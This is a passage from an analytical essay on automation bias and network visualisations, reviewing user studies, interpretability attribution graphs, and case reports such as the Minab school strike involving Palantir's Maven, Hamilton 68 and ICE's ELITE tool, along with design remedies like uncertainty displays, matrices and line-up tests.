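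The paper also reports exactly the same overall test result for judging solutions, identifying wrong steps and time taken, which is almost certainly a mistake. The separate comparisons between the graph and plain text have their own figures, which still support the finding on accuracy.

### Why the errors were easy to check

One of the maths problems asks for the area in square feet of a bathroom that is 10 six-inch tiles wide and 20 long. A graph of the solution might show a length of 120 inches leading to 10 feet, and then to an area of 50 square feet. If it showed 12 feet instead of 10, a student could spot the mistake by comparing just two nodes. Everything needed to check the solution was on the screen, and the students could have solved the problem themselves.

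An investigation graph rarely works like this. No calculation can establish that the Anna Novak who used a garage is the same person as the A. Novak in another claim. The reviewer has to open both files, which may not contain the answer. She also has no short problem statement to compare with the finished cluster.

The students' only job was to look for mistakes. An investigator with 200 alerts to clear can skip that check, and a graph might help her much less if she never opens the details.

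### When the software also marks the errors

*When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) describes ReasonDiag, a more ambitious system for the same kind of work. It turns a language model's long written reasoning into two linked diagrams. It also tries to detect errors by checking factual claims against web sources and using a logic program to test whether each step follows from earlier ones. Suspect steps appear in red, and red lines show which later steps depend on them.

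Sixteen people tried the system on two examples and then gave interviews. One maths student used it on a 97-step calculation. She clicked on the final answer, followed the red path back, and found the place where the model had failed to reduce a digit after borrowing from it. Another participant noticed that the model had first described some baseball statistics as uncertain and later treated them as fact, without new evidence. Both errors would have been hard to find in pages of text.

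Participants gave the system an average of 6.25 out of 7 for helping them locate wrong steps. But on a test set of 13 reasoning texts, only 30.6% of the steps its error detector flagged were real errors, although it found 80.1% of the errors. At these rates, a text with ten wrong steps would have about 26 steps marked in red, of which eight would be real errors and 18 would be false alarms. The other two errors would be unmarked.

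Chen and colleagues accept the false alarms because people can check a short list of suspect steps more easily than a whole text. This is reasonable if people do check those steps. A user who assumes every red step is wrong would reject many correct ones, and a user who checks only the red steps would miss the other two errors. The system also marks later steps that depend on a suspect one, so one false alarm can lead to more.

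The study had no comparison group and did not report how many errors participants found or how often they accepted a false alarm. The high ratings therefore show that people liked ReasonDiag but do not establish that it improved their judgement. Some participants found the links hard to read when one step affected many others. One said it became "impossible to tell which node connects to which".

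### Confidence in a visual tool

Expert users can also feel more confident with a visual tool even when no one knows whether it makes them more accurate. *Familiarity Vs Trust* (Dasgupta, Lee and colleagues, 2017) compared a new interactive tool called Active Data Biology with familiar software such as Excel and the statistics program R. The participants were 34 staff and interns with a background in biology at an American national laboratory. Roughly half used each kind of software to answer six questions about cancer data, such as which group of patients had the worst outlook.

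After each question, participants rated their certainty from 1 to 5, averaging 3.43 with the visual tool and 2.98 with the familiar methods. Those using the familiar methods felt uncertain or skipped the question 41.7% of the time, compared with 18.5% for those using the visual tool. The difference was clearest on questions that required interpretation and among less experienced participants.

The greater confidence may have been justified. The visual tool did the statistics automatically, while people using Excel or R had to work them out themselves in limited time. But Dasgupta and colleagues defined trust as confidence in the answer, not accuracy, and they say they could not test for over-trust. The main comparison also treated the answers as independent, although each person gave several, which makes the difference look more certain than it is.

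One experienced scientist said that to trust the tool fully, they would need time to find out what it was doing and whether its statistical tests were appropriate. But the scientist also said it was so fast that "I almost couldn't afford not to use it". An investigator under pressure might likewise use such a tool and leave the checking for later.

### Data scientists and planted faults

Technical knowledge does not guarantee good checking. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists use software that charts how each piece of information affects a model's predictions. The researchers had planted faults in the data, which came from an American census and recorded whether people earned more than $50,000.

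In one case, researchers changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38. The chart then showed a spike at that age, which falsely suggested that being 38 led to a high income. Only four of the 11 participants identified the problem. Three noticed that two columns gave the same information about education, and three noticed that working hours had arbitrary categories.

The hardest fault to find was the use of "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt" for the same kind of job. Only one person identified it, even though the participants worked with data for a living and could see the separate names. The same kind of splitting error can turn one suspect into several nodes in a network graph.

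Participants did better on other problems. Ten recognised that a model trained on 1994 data might not work well today, and eight found possible improvements by looking at the model's errors. The charts could therefore be useful, but people had to know what to look for. Because no group worked without charts, it is unclear whether people missed more faults with them than they would have with a table.

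Kaur and colleagues also surveyed 197 data scientists. Few participants in the research could accurately describe what the charts showed, even with a standard tutorial. Some trusted the software because it had charts and was publicly available. Participants tended to favour deploying a model despite noticing suspicious features, even when the researchers had altered the explanations to make no sense. More experienced data scientists did this less.

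### Human and algorithmic recommendations

Some dashboards also choose which charts a person sees. In *Vis Ex Machina*, Zehrung, Singhal and colleagues (2021) tested whether people care if a human or an algorithm chose the charts. They asked 114 people to plan a film pitch using one of two panels of six charts. The researchers made both panels themselves and randomly labeled one as human-curated and the other as algorithmically generated.

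Before choosing a panel, 60% of participants said they preferred human recommendations and 15% preferred algorithmic ones, although the question was about songs. Their choices then split almost evenly between the human and algorithmic labels. The most common reason participants gave for their choice, in 60 of the 112 usable answers, was that the charts contained useful or interesting information. About 14% of participants kept to the source they had said they preferred even when its panel was less relevant by the researchers' measure.

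None of the charts was wrong, so this experiment did not measure over-reliance. But the participants, like the radiologists who relied on AI advice they had rated poorly, did not act on their stated opinion of algorithms.

### Suggestions on an interactive map

In *Guided By AI*, Ha, Monadjemi and Ottley (2024) measured use of an AI assistant's suggestions as well as trust. They analyzed data from 392 people who searched an interactive map of a fictional city for social media posts about an epidemic. Participants could filter the posts, read one by pointing at it, and tag it for investigation. Most also had the AI assistant, which learned from their first three tags and then suggested ten more posts at a time.

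The suggestions came in four versions. Some people saw plain dots, and others saw the assistant's confidence as a percentage, the word that had most influenced the suggestion, or both. Which version people saw made no significant difference to how often they used the suggestions, how often they accepted irrelevant ones, or how much they said they trusted the assistant. Overall, 71% said they trusted it, which left limited room for an explanation to increase trust.

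The difficulty of the search mattered more. About 36% of the posts were about illness in the easy version, compared with 9% in the hard one. People used suggestions from 50% of the batches they received in the easy version and 57% in the hard one, even though the assistant was less accurate in the hard version and they reported trusting it slightly less.

Of the suggestions people accepted, 1.45% were irrelevant in the easy version and 2.97% in the hard one. Ha and colleagues call this over-reliance, but it is not the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted. It would be higher in the hard version even if people were equally careful, because more of the suggestions were wrong. Both rates are very low.

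People with the assistant found a median of 16 different symptoms, compared with 14 for those without it, so the assistant did not generally narrow their search. It could have done so because it learned only from their own tags, and a person who tagged only coughs might have received more and more posts about coughing. This is evidence against the fear that suggestions always reinforce a first impression, although a reviewer with a particular suspect in mind might behave differently.

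### The cost of checking

These results make more sense if people decide whether a check is worth the effort. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that many explanations fail because checking them takes about as much work as doing the task alone. In one earlier experiment, people answered questions about a passage. Reading the AI's explanation took about as much effort as reading the passage, and accepting the AI's answer took much less.

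In experiments with mazes, people relied on wrong answers to easy mazes equally often with and without an explanation. When the maze was harder, an explanation reduced over-reliance because checking the suggested route was much easier than solving the maze. Explanations that were easier to understand helped more, and people also over-relied less when a correct answer earned them more money.

A simple inequality captures much of the argument. A reviewer has reason to check when:

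*p* × *L* > *c*

A reviewer should check an output when *pL* is greater than *c*, where *p* is how likely she thinks the output is to be wrong, *L* is the time she would lose by accepting a wrong output, and *c* is the time checking takes. Suppose a wrong referral would mean 60 minutes of extra work, and she thinks one referral in ten is wrong. Checking then saves her six minutes on average, before subtracting the time it takes. She should check if the graph lets her open the relevant records in two minutes, but not if she has to search the archive for ten.

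An interactive display can encourage checking by lowering *c*. But if the display looks thorough, it can also lower the reviewer's estimate of *p*. If she comes to believe that only one referral in 50 is wrong, she will expect a check to save just 1.2 minutes on average, so even a two-minute check will no longer seem worthwhile.

In the maths experiment, the interactive formats made checking easier and the students had been told to look for errors, so they had little reason to stop checking. The extra panels in the bar exam experiment by Correll and colleagues may have discouraged checking, because they gave people more reasons to believe the model but no practical way to discover that it used only race and gender. Checking was also hard for the data scientists, who had to understand the charts and then trace an odd shape back to the data.

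On the epidemic map, users could check a suggestion just by pointing at a post and reading it. A keyword or a percentage could hardly make this easier, which may be why the explanations had no effect. The hard version contained fewer relevant posts, but each was still quick to read, whereas in a harder maze every answer takes longer to check.

This account fits the findings well, but only the maze studies deliberately varied the effort and benefits of checking. For the other experiments, it is an interpretation made after the results were known. People may also misjudge the chance of an error, or accept an answer without weighing whether to check it.

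A reviewer may check too little even if she perfectly weighs the consequences for herself, because the person whose account she freezes bears much of the harm from a mistake. *L* may therefore be small for her even when it is very large for him.

### Graphs of a language model's internal steps

Attribution graphs can take a lot of work to check. They trace part of the computation inside a language model as it answers one prompt. Nodes stand for features, which are internal patterns that researchers have matched to ideas such as "Texas", and links show how strongly one feature contributes to another. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, presented the method in two 2025 papers, *Circuit Tracing* and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*.

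In one example, the model had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and the graph showed a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin. The researchers tested this path by replacing the features for Texas with those for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". If the path had played no part in the answer, the change should have made no difference. This test is much stronger evidence than a convincing graph, because the researchers changed the model itself and the result could have proved them wrong.

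The graph shows a replacement model, which researchers train to imitate parts of the original using features that are easier to interpret. The replacement may reach the same answer in a different way. Error nodes in the graph mark computation that remains unexplained. The method also does not explain how the model selects which earlier words to attend to, which is sometimes the most important part of the explanation.

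The full graphs are too large to read easily, so Anthropic's researchers remove less important nodes and group similar ones by hand. A reader of the finished diagram sees a few clear labels and arrows, but checking them means going back through the features and repeating the experiments. The researchers say it can take hours to understand the graph for a prompt of only tens of words. They also report that the method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that most of the published examples are successes.

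## What happened when operational displays rested on poor data

Real failures are harder to study than experiments because investigators have to reconstruct which outputs were wrong and what people did with them, often from secret files and anonymous accounts. The most serious recent case is an American missile strike on an Iranian school. The military approved the strike with the help of a targeting display and an out-of-date record.

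### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The school stood beside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces, and its building had once been part of that base. In *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*, a New York Times article from March, Barnes, Schmitt and colleagues describe satellite images that show how the site changed. A fence went up between the building and the base sometime between 2013 and 2016. Watchtowers disappeared, three public entrances opened, and a sports field appeared on the asphalt.

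Death counts differ. Airwars, a London group that tracks conflicts, identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children, and puts the total between 157 and 168, according to the Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). A United Nations fact-finding mission also reported 157 dead, and Amnesty International reported 156. Some reports cite Iranian state media as saying 168 people died, while others cite it as saying 168 children and 14 teachers died.

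A preliminary military inquiry found the United States responsible, as Barnes and colleagues reported in March. President Trump has repeatedly doubted this, and the Pentagon has not published its findings. Most of what is known about the targeting process therefore comes from unnamed officials.

### What the display showed

Planners used the Maven Smart System, made by the American software company Palantir. According to Military Times, it combines satellite imagery, drone footage, radar and intercepted signals in one interface, classifies targets and recommends weapons. In the Semafor article *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) describes staff planning strikes by clicking, dragging and dropping, which reduces hours or days of work to minutes.

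Maven also uses Claude, Anthropic's language model, but accounts of its role differ. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Barnes and colleagues write that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers.

The most detailed account of Maven's part in the strike comes from Bloomberg, which spoke to people involved in the Pentagon's inquiry. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), these people told Bloomberg that military records still labelled the school as an IRGC facility and that Maven included it among the sites it recommended for attack on the first day.

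These accounts do not describe how the site looked on the screen. Reviewers may have seen a symbol on a map, a line in a ranked list, or both. No published evidence yet shows that the visual design caused the error, so the case does not test whether a graph or map leads people to accept more mistakes than a plain list.

### The record beneath the display

According to Barnes and colleagues, the Defense Intelligence Agency, which helps develop targets, had wrongly coded the building as military in the data it passed to US Central Command (CENTCOM), the headquarters running the war.

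According to The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times report, one analyst had noticed years earlier that the site had changed and recorded this in 2019 in a digital tool that had no connection to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several more times without updating the database. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

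This resembles a splitting error in entity resolution, because the military held two unlinked descriptions of one building. A reviewer who read every field of the target record would have found only a military facility. To discover the mistake, she would have needed the analyst's note, a comparison of old and new images, or a source outside the military. The school had its own website and social media accounts, and Albergotti mentions that even a scan of Iranian business listings found it.

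### What the reviewers did

Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeting specialists, lawyers and commanders reviewed the site, according to The New Indian Express's account of the Bloomberg investigation. Confidence in the site's military label reportedly stayed high at every stage.

Extra reviewers give little protection if they all depend on the same record. Suppose each of five reviewers has a 50% chance of noticing a mistake. If they use separate evidence, the chance that all five miss it is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If they all read the same record and react the same way, the chance is still 50%. Each approval may also make the next reviewer more confident, even though it adds no evidence.

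The reviewers also had little time. The United States hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and officials told Bloomberg that staff had only days to assess and approve them after negotiations with Iran collapsed. A single team working round the clock for three days would have had about four minutes for each target, and ten teams working in parallel would have had about 43. Even if 99% of the records had been correct, a list of 1,000 targets would have included ten mistakes.

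Staff may have skipped checks that could have caught the error. Albergotti's sources said people normally review targets again in the last 24 to 48 hours. If they notice something odd, they can ask for software to compare satellite images taken at different times, but it is unclear whether anyone did. The Decoder describes an optional process called target vetting, which tests the accuracy of the underlying intelligence. CENTCOM reviewed targets before the war, but it is also unclear whether it used this process.

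Specialists in preventing civilian harm did not examine the site, according to Bloomberg's sources. Their team at CENTCOM had shrunk from ten people to one, though officials later refilled a few posts. Wes Bryant, who used to work at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told the Associated Press that cuts there had stopped work on updating the lists of schools, hospitals and other sites that the military should not attack.

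### Whether staff relied too much on Maven

The earliest reports played down the role of AI. Officials told Barnes and colleagues that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Albergotti's sources blamed the people who gather intelligence and build target lists. He argues that AI would probably not have made the same mistake, because it could have examined the satellite images more closely or searched the internet.

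Bloomberg's sources later gave a different account, according to Hindustan Times. They said some CENTCOM staff relied too heavily on AI, especially Maven, and expected it to flag dated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. One of Bloomberg's sources said that after the strike, the company built new tools to re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inaccuracies that human reviewers might have missed.

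These accounts are compatible. People can create a mistake in a database, and others can then miss it because they expect software to catch it. If staff took the absence of a warning as a sign that the record was current, they made an omission error, like the students in the 1999 experiment who waited for the monitoring aid to prompt them. Palantir's statement is consistent with this, because if checking the intelligence was never Maven's job, any staff who expected Maven to do it were mistaken.

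According to 2024 Pentagon data cited by Military Times, Maven identified objects correctly roughly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and less than 30% of the time in conditions such as bad weather. These figures are only indirect evidence about Minab, because the school's label came from a database and the software may have improved since.

Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* summarises CNN's July report that the Pentagon's targeting systems already carried warnings that some Iranian records were out of date. This is harder to reconcile with the idea that staff were waiting for a warning. Three sources said senior commanders approved some strikes despite the warnings, and two of them said they did so for "expediency" and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school.

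*US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026), citing the same CNN report, adds that much of the intelligence on the first targets was more than ten years old. "It was obviously old info," one source told CNN. Analysts had updated mobile and more threatening targets first, which left fixed sites such as the school largely unverified.

If commanders saw a warning about the Minab site and approved the strike anyway, automation bias is a poor explanation, because they would have knowingly taken a risk by discounting an automated warning. But the warnings may have been in the databases without appearing on Maven's screen. In that case, CENTCOM staff could have expected Maven to flag old records even though it didn't display the relevant warnings, and both CNN's and Bloomberg's sources could be right. The published accounts do not establish which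 happened.

Even a visible warning about old data might not have helped much. If hundreds of records carried the same warning, it would not have distinguished the school from real bases with equally old records. Someone would still have had to check each site, and time was short.

### The Hamilton 68 dashboard

Journalists faced a similar problem with Hamilton 68, a public dashboard whose data they could not inspect. The Alliance for Securing Democracy, a project of the German Marshall Fund in Washington, launched it in August 2017. The dashboard showed which hashtags, topics and links were popular among about 600 Twitter accounts that the Alliance described as linked to Russian influence efforts. The Alliance kept the list of accounts secret.

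Many news stories treated changes on the dashboard as evidence that Russian bots were promoting a hashtag or political cause. Twitter's staff worked out which accounts the dashboard tracked and doubted that interpretation. In internal emails that the journalist Matt Taibbi published in January 2023, Yoel Roth, a senior member of Twitter's trust and safety staff, complained that the dashboard wrongly labelled legitimate, right-leaning users as Russian bots.

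The Alliance replied that it had never described all the accounts as automated or controlled by Russia. Its list also included people who spread Russian themes on their own initiative, and it said it had tried to correct journalists who misdescribed the list.

Even as the Alliance described it, the dashboard could not support many of the stories. Suppose 60 of the 600 accounts belonged to Russian operators and the other 540 to ordinary American conservatives. A hashtag popular with conservatives could top the chart even if none of the Russian accounts had used it. A journalist looking at the chart could not have told the two groups apart.

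The remaining dispute is over how much to blame the people who chose the accounts and how much to blame the journalists who simplified the results. Twitter had an interest in playing down foreign manipulation of its platform, so it was not a neutral judge. But outsiders could not easily check either side's claims at the time because the list was secret.

### Addresses on a map for immigration officers

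US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has a Palantir tool called ELITE, short for Enhanced Leads Identification & Targeting for Enforcement. The news site 404 Media reported in January 2026 that ELITE fills a map with potential deportation targets, opens a dossier on each person, and gives a confidence score for the person's current address. *Karp Sells Palantir as a Rights Guardian. Here's What It Runs*, from the newsletter Banner and Backbone, cites this report secondhand, using a summary by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group.

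The addresses reportedly come from several sources, including the federal health department, which runs the Medicaid insurance programme for people on low incomes. 404 Media based its report partly on court testimony by agents in Oregon. KFF, a health policy organisation, warned that it is impossible to use such data to isolate immigrants who are in the country unlawfully.

None of this documents a case in which ELITE showed a wrong address or led agents to the wrong person, or establishes how agents use the score. Neither Palantir nor the Department of Homeland Security, which oversees ICE, answered Fortune magazine's questions about this. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, argues more generally that the company's software protects privacy because it can limit what each official sees and log what officials do.

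A score of 95 would concern only whether a person lives at an address, not whether the government has grounds to deport that person. An agent who saw the score on a map of "targets" could easily misread it as confidence in the whole case.

The score also has to match how often the addresses are correct. If addresses with a score of 90 are correct 90% of the time, agents who visit 200 of them will go to about 20 wrong homes. Military Times describes an experimental US Air Force targeting system that reported 90% confidence in 2021 but was right only about 25% of the time in real conditions. At that rate, about 150 of the 200 visits would be to the wrong home. Nobody outside the government seems to have published a comparable test of ELITE.

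### What case reports can show about cause

Case reports can show that a type of failure is possible and how it happened, but they are much weaker evidence of how often it happens or whether a display made it more likely.

In 1999, during the Kosovo war, the CIA used outdated maps and mistook the Chinese embassy in Belgrade for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. The resulting airstrike killed three Chinese citizens. Barnes and colleagues recount that military planners had assumed the CIA had verified the site. Outdated data and misplaced confidence can therefore cause a disaster without a system like Maven. Maven could still have contributed in the Minab case, because faster software can give reviewers more targets and less time for each.

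The cases that become public are also a biased sample. Journalists investigate a strike on a school, but they rarely learn about a wrong target that staff removed from the list. Suppose reviewers with Maven miss two of every 20 wrong records and reviewers without it miss four. Maven would have halved the missed errors, but strikes resulting from the two that remained might still make it look dangerous. A system might also look safer than it is, because it can cause many small errors that nobody reports.

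The strike might not have happened if someone had updated the target database, if CENTCOM had allowed more time, or if a civilian-harm specialist had examined the site. An investigator who asks only whether Maven was to blame could overlook these causes. The people who supply the evidence also have reasons to emphasise particular causes. Palantir has contracts to protect, military officials may prefer to blame software or another agency, and former civilian-harm staff have an interest in showing that the cuts mattered.

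The Pentagon's inquiry could settle some of these questions. The officer in charge submitted a report to CENTCOM in April, but CENTCOM kept it for further review. In July, Cohen reported in CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that leaders had not ordered the Defense Intelligence Agency to do the full analysis that normally follows a noteworthy strike. A US official told CNN that the inquiry was meant to replace that analysis. Bloomberg reported in October that senior officials planned to hold back the findings until after the midterm elections. As of 22 November, the Pentagon had not explained why the strike happened, according to 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), which relays a report in The Atlantic.

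Investigators would need Maven's logs to judge whether the display contributed. The logs might show whether the age of the Minab record or any warning was visible, who opened the underlying files, and how long each reviewer spent on the site. Investigators would also need to know how many of the other targets had wrong records and how many of those the reviewers rejected. They could then calculate over-reliance as in an experiment. But if every reviewer used the same display, investigators could not tell, even from complete logs, whether a plain list would have led to fewer mistakes.

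## Showing uncertainty, sources and alternative views

Software often draws a doubtful link as a plain solid line, so the reviewer cannot tell it from a confirmed one. Designers can restore some of the missing detail or add a second picture for comparison. There is little direct evidence that these remedies help people reject wrong links, and they all take up screen space and reading time.

### Drawing doubtful links differently

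The simplest way to show that a link is doubtful is to make it thinner, fainter, dashed or blurred. *EntityWeaver* (Šmajdek and Bohak, 2026) describes a system that lets users adjust how doubtful links look in graphs of names taken from documents. If a document mentions "A. Novak", most software would merge that name with Anna Novak and show a single node. EntityWeaver would keep "A. Novak" as a separate node and could link it to both Anna and her mother, with a confidence score for each link. The reviewer can read the original text beside the graph and correct a wrong match.

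If the matching software provides no confidence scores, EntityWeaver divides the confidence equally among the candidates, so Anna and her mother would each get 0.5. A reviewer might mistake this for an estimate of how likely each match is, although it only reflects the number of candidates. When the system links a person to a document, it uses the highest score among all the mentions in that document, so one overconfident match is enough to make the link look reliable.

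Line thickness can also be ambiguous. Some graphs use thick lines for frequent contact, so when thickness shows certainty instead, a reviewer may mistake a certain but trivial link for a close relationship. If she fades out the least certain links to reduce clutter, the graph again looks tidy and hides the uncertainty.

Another approach is to show many possible versions of the network in quick succession. A link with a 30% chance of being real then appears in about 30% of the frames. Zhang and colleagues developed this method, called network hypothetical outcome plots. *Designing Shared Information Displays for Agents of Varying Strategic Sophistication* (2023) describes a version that shows 1,000 networks for 0.2 seconds each and keeps every node in the same place.

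Suppose three doubtful links join two groups, and each has an independent 30% chance of being real. The chance that the groups are connected at all is:

1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66%

The animation would show the groups connected in about two out of three frames, a proportion that would be hard to work out from three faint lines. But a full cycle takes 200 seconds, and the reviewer has to judge from memory how often the connection appeared.

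The animation can also hide a merging error. Suppose the software cannot determine whether the two David Browns are one man, so it gives each of the second David's ten links a 50% chance of belonging to the first. In reality, either all ten belong to the first David or none do. If the software samples each link separately, all ten will be missing in only one frame out of 1,024 on average, so the reviewer will almost never see the version with two separate men.

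Most of the evidence on such displays comes from simpler charts. According to *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (2020), animations of random outcomes tend to reduce lay people's errors in estimating the size of an effect. *Trust Junk and Evil Knobs* (Wall, Matzen and colleagues, 2024) summarises a less encouraging study by Padilla and colleagues, in which people viewed forecasts of US Covid deaths.

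Participants most trusted charts that showed a single forecast or a shaded 95% confidence interval, but they predicted the trend poorly from these charts. When the researchers relabelled the interval as 25%, 50% or 99%, trust did not change in proportion, so participants seem to have paid little attention to what the shading meant. Trust and accuracy both improved as the chart showed more forecasts, and levelled off at six to nine. Showing a handful of possible networks might therefore work better than showing one or 1,000, though networks are much harder to compare than lines on a chart.

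### Showing the source and age of each link

Provenance is the record of a displayed item's source, date and processing. A graph could give all the links from one source the same mark, so that readers would see that the 190 links among 20 people arrested at a demonstration came from a single police report. Dates would show that two people linked by a shared address had rented the flat five years apart.

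A date helps only if the reviewer knows whether it refers to when an event happened, when someone entered it in a database, or when someone last checked the entry. Staff reviewed the record of the school in Minab several times without correcting it, so a "last reviewed" date could have made the record look more reliable than it was.

Source marks also clutter a graph, and people may overlook them when it is crowded, as they seem to have done on Elhamdadi and colleagues' complex charts. Showing sources only when the reviewer clicks on a link avoids the clutter, but then she has to suspect the link before she can learn why it is doubtful.

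Provenance can also increase trust for the wrong reason. Wall and colleagues point out that people trust a model more if they trust the organisation behind it, and that a respected organisation's logo can have this effect even if it has no bearing on how the model works. An insurer's graph with a police logo might look authoritative even if the police supplied only one of its links.

### Credibility scores on linked data

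Software can estimate how credible a claim is instead of showing where it came from. *Truth, Lies, and Data* (Schaffer, Abdelzaher and colleagues, 2014) tested this with 285 online workers. The workers searched more than 400 messages about an earthquake and riots in a fictional region and answered four questions, such as which city most needed search and rescue.

Half of the participants saw credibility scores from a program called Apollo. Apollo repeatedly rates claims by the reliability of the sources that support them, and sources by the credibility of their claims. It gives less weight to rumours that only one social group has spread. The messages appeared in a spreadsheet or in one of two more complex displays with linked lists. None of the displays was a node-link drawing, the usual form of network graph.

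People with the scores were not significantly more accurate than people without them, perhaps because many hardly used the scores. Those who answered three or four questions correctly used the scores 47% more than those who answered fewer. The scores may have helped them, or careful people may have both used the scores more and given better answers.

Even this difference is uncertain, because the paper reports the p-value once as 0.0463, which is just significant, and twice as 0.463, which is not close to significant.

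Participants who used the scores heavily took 27% longer to answer the questions. Participants with the more complex displays said they relied more on the scores (average ratings of 3.87 and 3.74) than those with the spreadsheet (3.24). Schaffer and colleagues suggest that frustration with a display may make people rely on automation. If so, a confusing graph could increase reliance on the scores attached to it. However, the experiment did not measure how often people accepted false messages.

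### Matrices and summary views

A matrix shows a network as a grid, with the same people along the top and down the side. A mark in a cell means that two people are linked. The two triangles from the earlier example look like this, with the single link between them joining C and D:

| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | | 1 | 1 | | | |
| **B** | 1 | | 1 | | | |
| **C** | 1 | 1 | | 1 | | |
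| **D** | | | 1 | | 1 | 1 |
| **E** | | | | 1 | | 1 |
| **F** | | | | 1 | 1 | |

Each triangle forms a block, and no link can cover another. But the blocks depend on the order of the rows. If the order were A, D, B, E, C, F, the marks would be scattered and the groups hard to see. The software that sorts a matrix therefore influences what the reviewer sees, just as a layout algorithm does. Matrices can also become too large, since a network of 1,000 people needs a million cells.

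In *Investigating the Efficacy of Network Visualizations for Intelligence Tasks*, Berardi, Solovey and Cummings compared matrices with node-link drawings. They tested 60 US Air Force intelligence analysts, so their results are more relevant to investigators than those of most experiments with students. Each analyst received a printout of the same 34-person network in one of the two forms and had to identify its central people, its leaders and its two clusters. The network represented a terrorist group, but the data came from a karate club.

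Analysts with the node-link drawing identified central people and leaders significantly more accurately. They were also slightly better on average at finding the clusters, though not significantly. The researchers had expected the matrix to be better for this task. The differences in time were not significant either.

This comparison is close to the one needed to test the central hypothesis, because the two groups saw the same network in different forms. The result favours the graph for reading correct data. None of the links was deliberately false, so the experiment did not test which form made errors easier to catch.

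The result may also depend on the size of the network, which was small, because node-link drawings become harder to read as networks grow. Familiarity may also have mattered, since node-link drawings are standard in military intelligence and matrices are rare. Around ten of the analysts asked what the centrality scores meant, and some ignored the numbers and relied on colour and size. A second view is of little use if reviewers have to learn how to read it while working through alerts.

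A standard summary view is meant to avoid the arbitrary positions of a force-directed layout. In *Hairball Buster*, Allen, Matties and Peterson rank people by their number of links and plot these numbers as a falling curve. Dots above or below each person's point show how many links each of that person's contacts has. With a fixed rule for ties, the same data always produce the same picture.

In a network of jazz musicians who had performed together, the view showed that the eight best-connected musicians had all played with one another, which was impossible to see in the force-directed hairball. The method can handle a million nodes in about 45 seconds. However, the evidence for it is mainly worked examples like this one. The dots can also overlap when many people have the same number of links.

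A summary view also repeats any errors in the records. The merged David Brown entry would appear near the top of the curve, where an investigator would look first.

### Several layouts of the same data

A reviewer could also compare several force-directed layouts of the same network, each with different starting positions. If a suspect sits beside one group in the first layout and another group in the second, his position means little. In experiments by McGrath and colleagues, people found different groups in different drawings of one network. This suggests that the check is worthwhile, though the experiments did not test whether seeing several drawings improves decisions.

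The check can also falsely reassure the reviewer. If a false link joins two groups, every layout will probably place them close together. Five similar pictures might then seem like five pieces of evidence, although they all come from the same records. Comparing the layouts also takes effort, because the reviewer has to find the same people in a new place each time.

### The line-up test

A line-up test helps a reviewer judge whether a pattern in a graph is more than chance. Buja and colleagues introduced it in 2009, and *Human Factors Influencing Visual Statistical Inference* (2014) describes the usual form, in which the real picture appears among 19 generated ones.

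To test a network graph, an investigator would first state the claim, for example that the suspects form separate groups. She would then choose a null model, a way of generating networks that lack that structure. The software would generate 19 such networks, draw them and the real one with the same layout algorithm, remove the names and place the real graph at random among the others. A colleague who had never seen the real graph would then pick the one that looked most different.

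If the real network is no different from the generated ones, the colleague has a 1 in 20 chance of picking it. A correct pick is therefore evidence against the null model, comparable to a statistical test at the 5% level.

More viewers can strengthen the test. If five people chose at random and independently, the chance that two or more would pick the real graph is:

1 − 0.95⁵ − 5 × 0.05 × 0.95⁴ ≈ 2.3%

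But viewers of the same line-up do not choose independently. If one graph happens to look striking, they may all pick it, and there is a 1 in 20 chance that it is the real one. If all five always agreed, five correct picks would be no stronger evidence than one. *Model Choice and Diagnostics for Linear Mixed-Effects Models* (2015) therefore adjusts the calculation for this dependence. Using several line-ups with newly generated graphs would also help.

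The meaning of a correct pick depends on the null model. Three possible choices for a network are:

| What the generated networks keep | What a correct pick could mean |
|---|---|
| The number of people and links | The real network has hubs, groups or some other pattern that random links rarely produce |
| Each person's number of links | Something other than the hubs makes the real network look different |
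| The number of people at each event and the number of events each person attended | The overlap between events is unusual |

Suppose the investigator's graph includes the 20 people arrested at one demonstration. Under either of the first two models, their dense cluster would make the real graph easy to pick out, even if they were strangers. Under the third model, all 20 graphs would contain similar clusters, so this cluster would no longer identify the real one. The third model is therefore the fairest test of whether people keep meeting the same companions.

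*To design interfaces for exploratory data analysis* (2021) points out that it is hard to choose a model that matches everything except the claimed pattern. The investigator also has to choose the model before seeing the result, or she could keep changing it until the real graph stood out.

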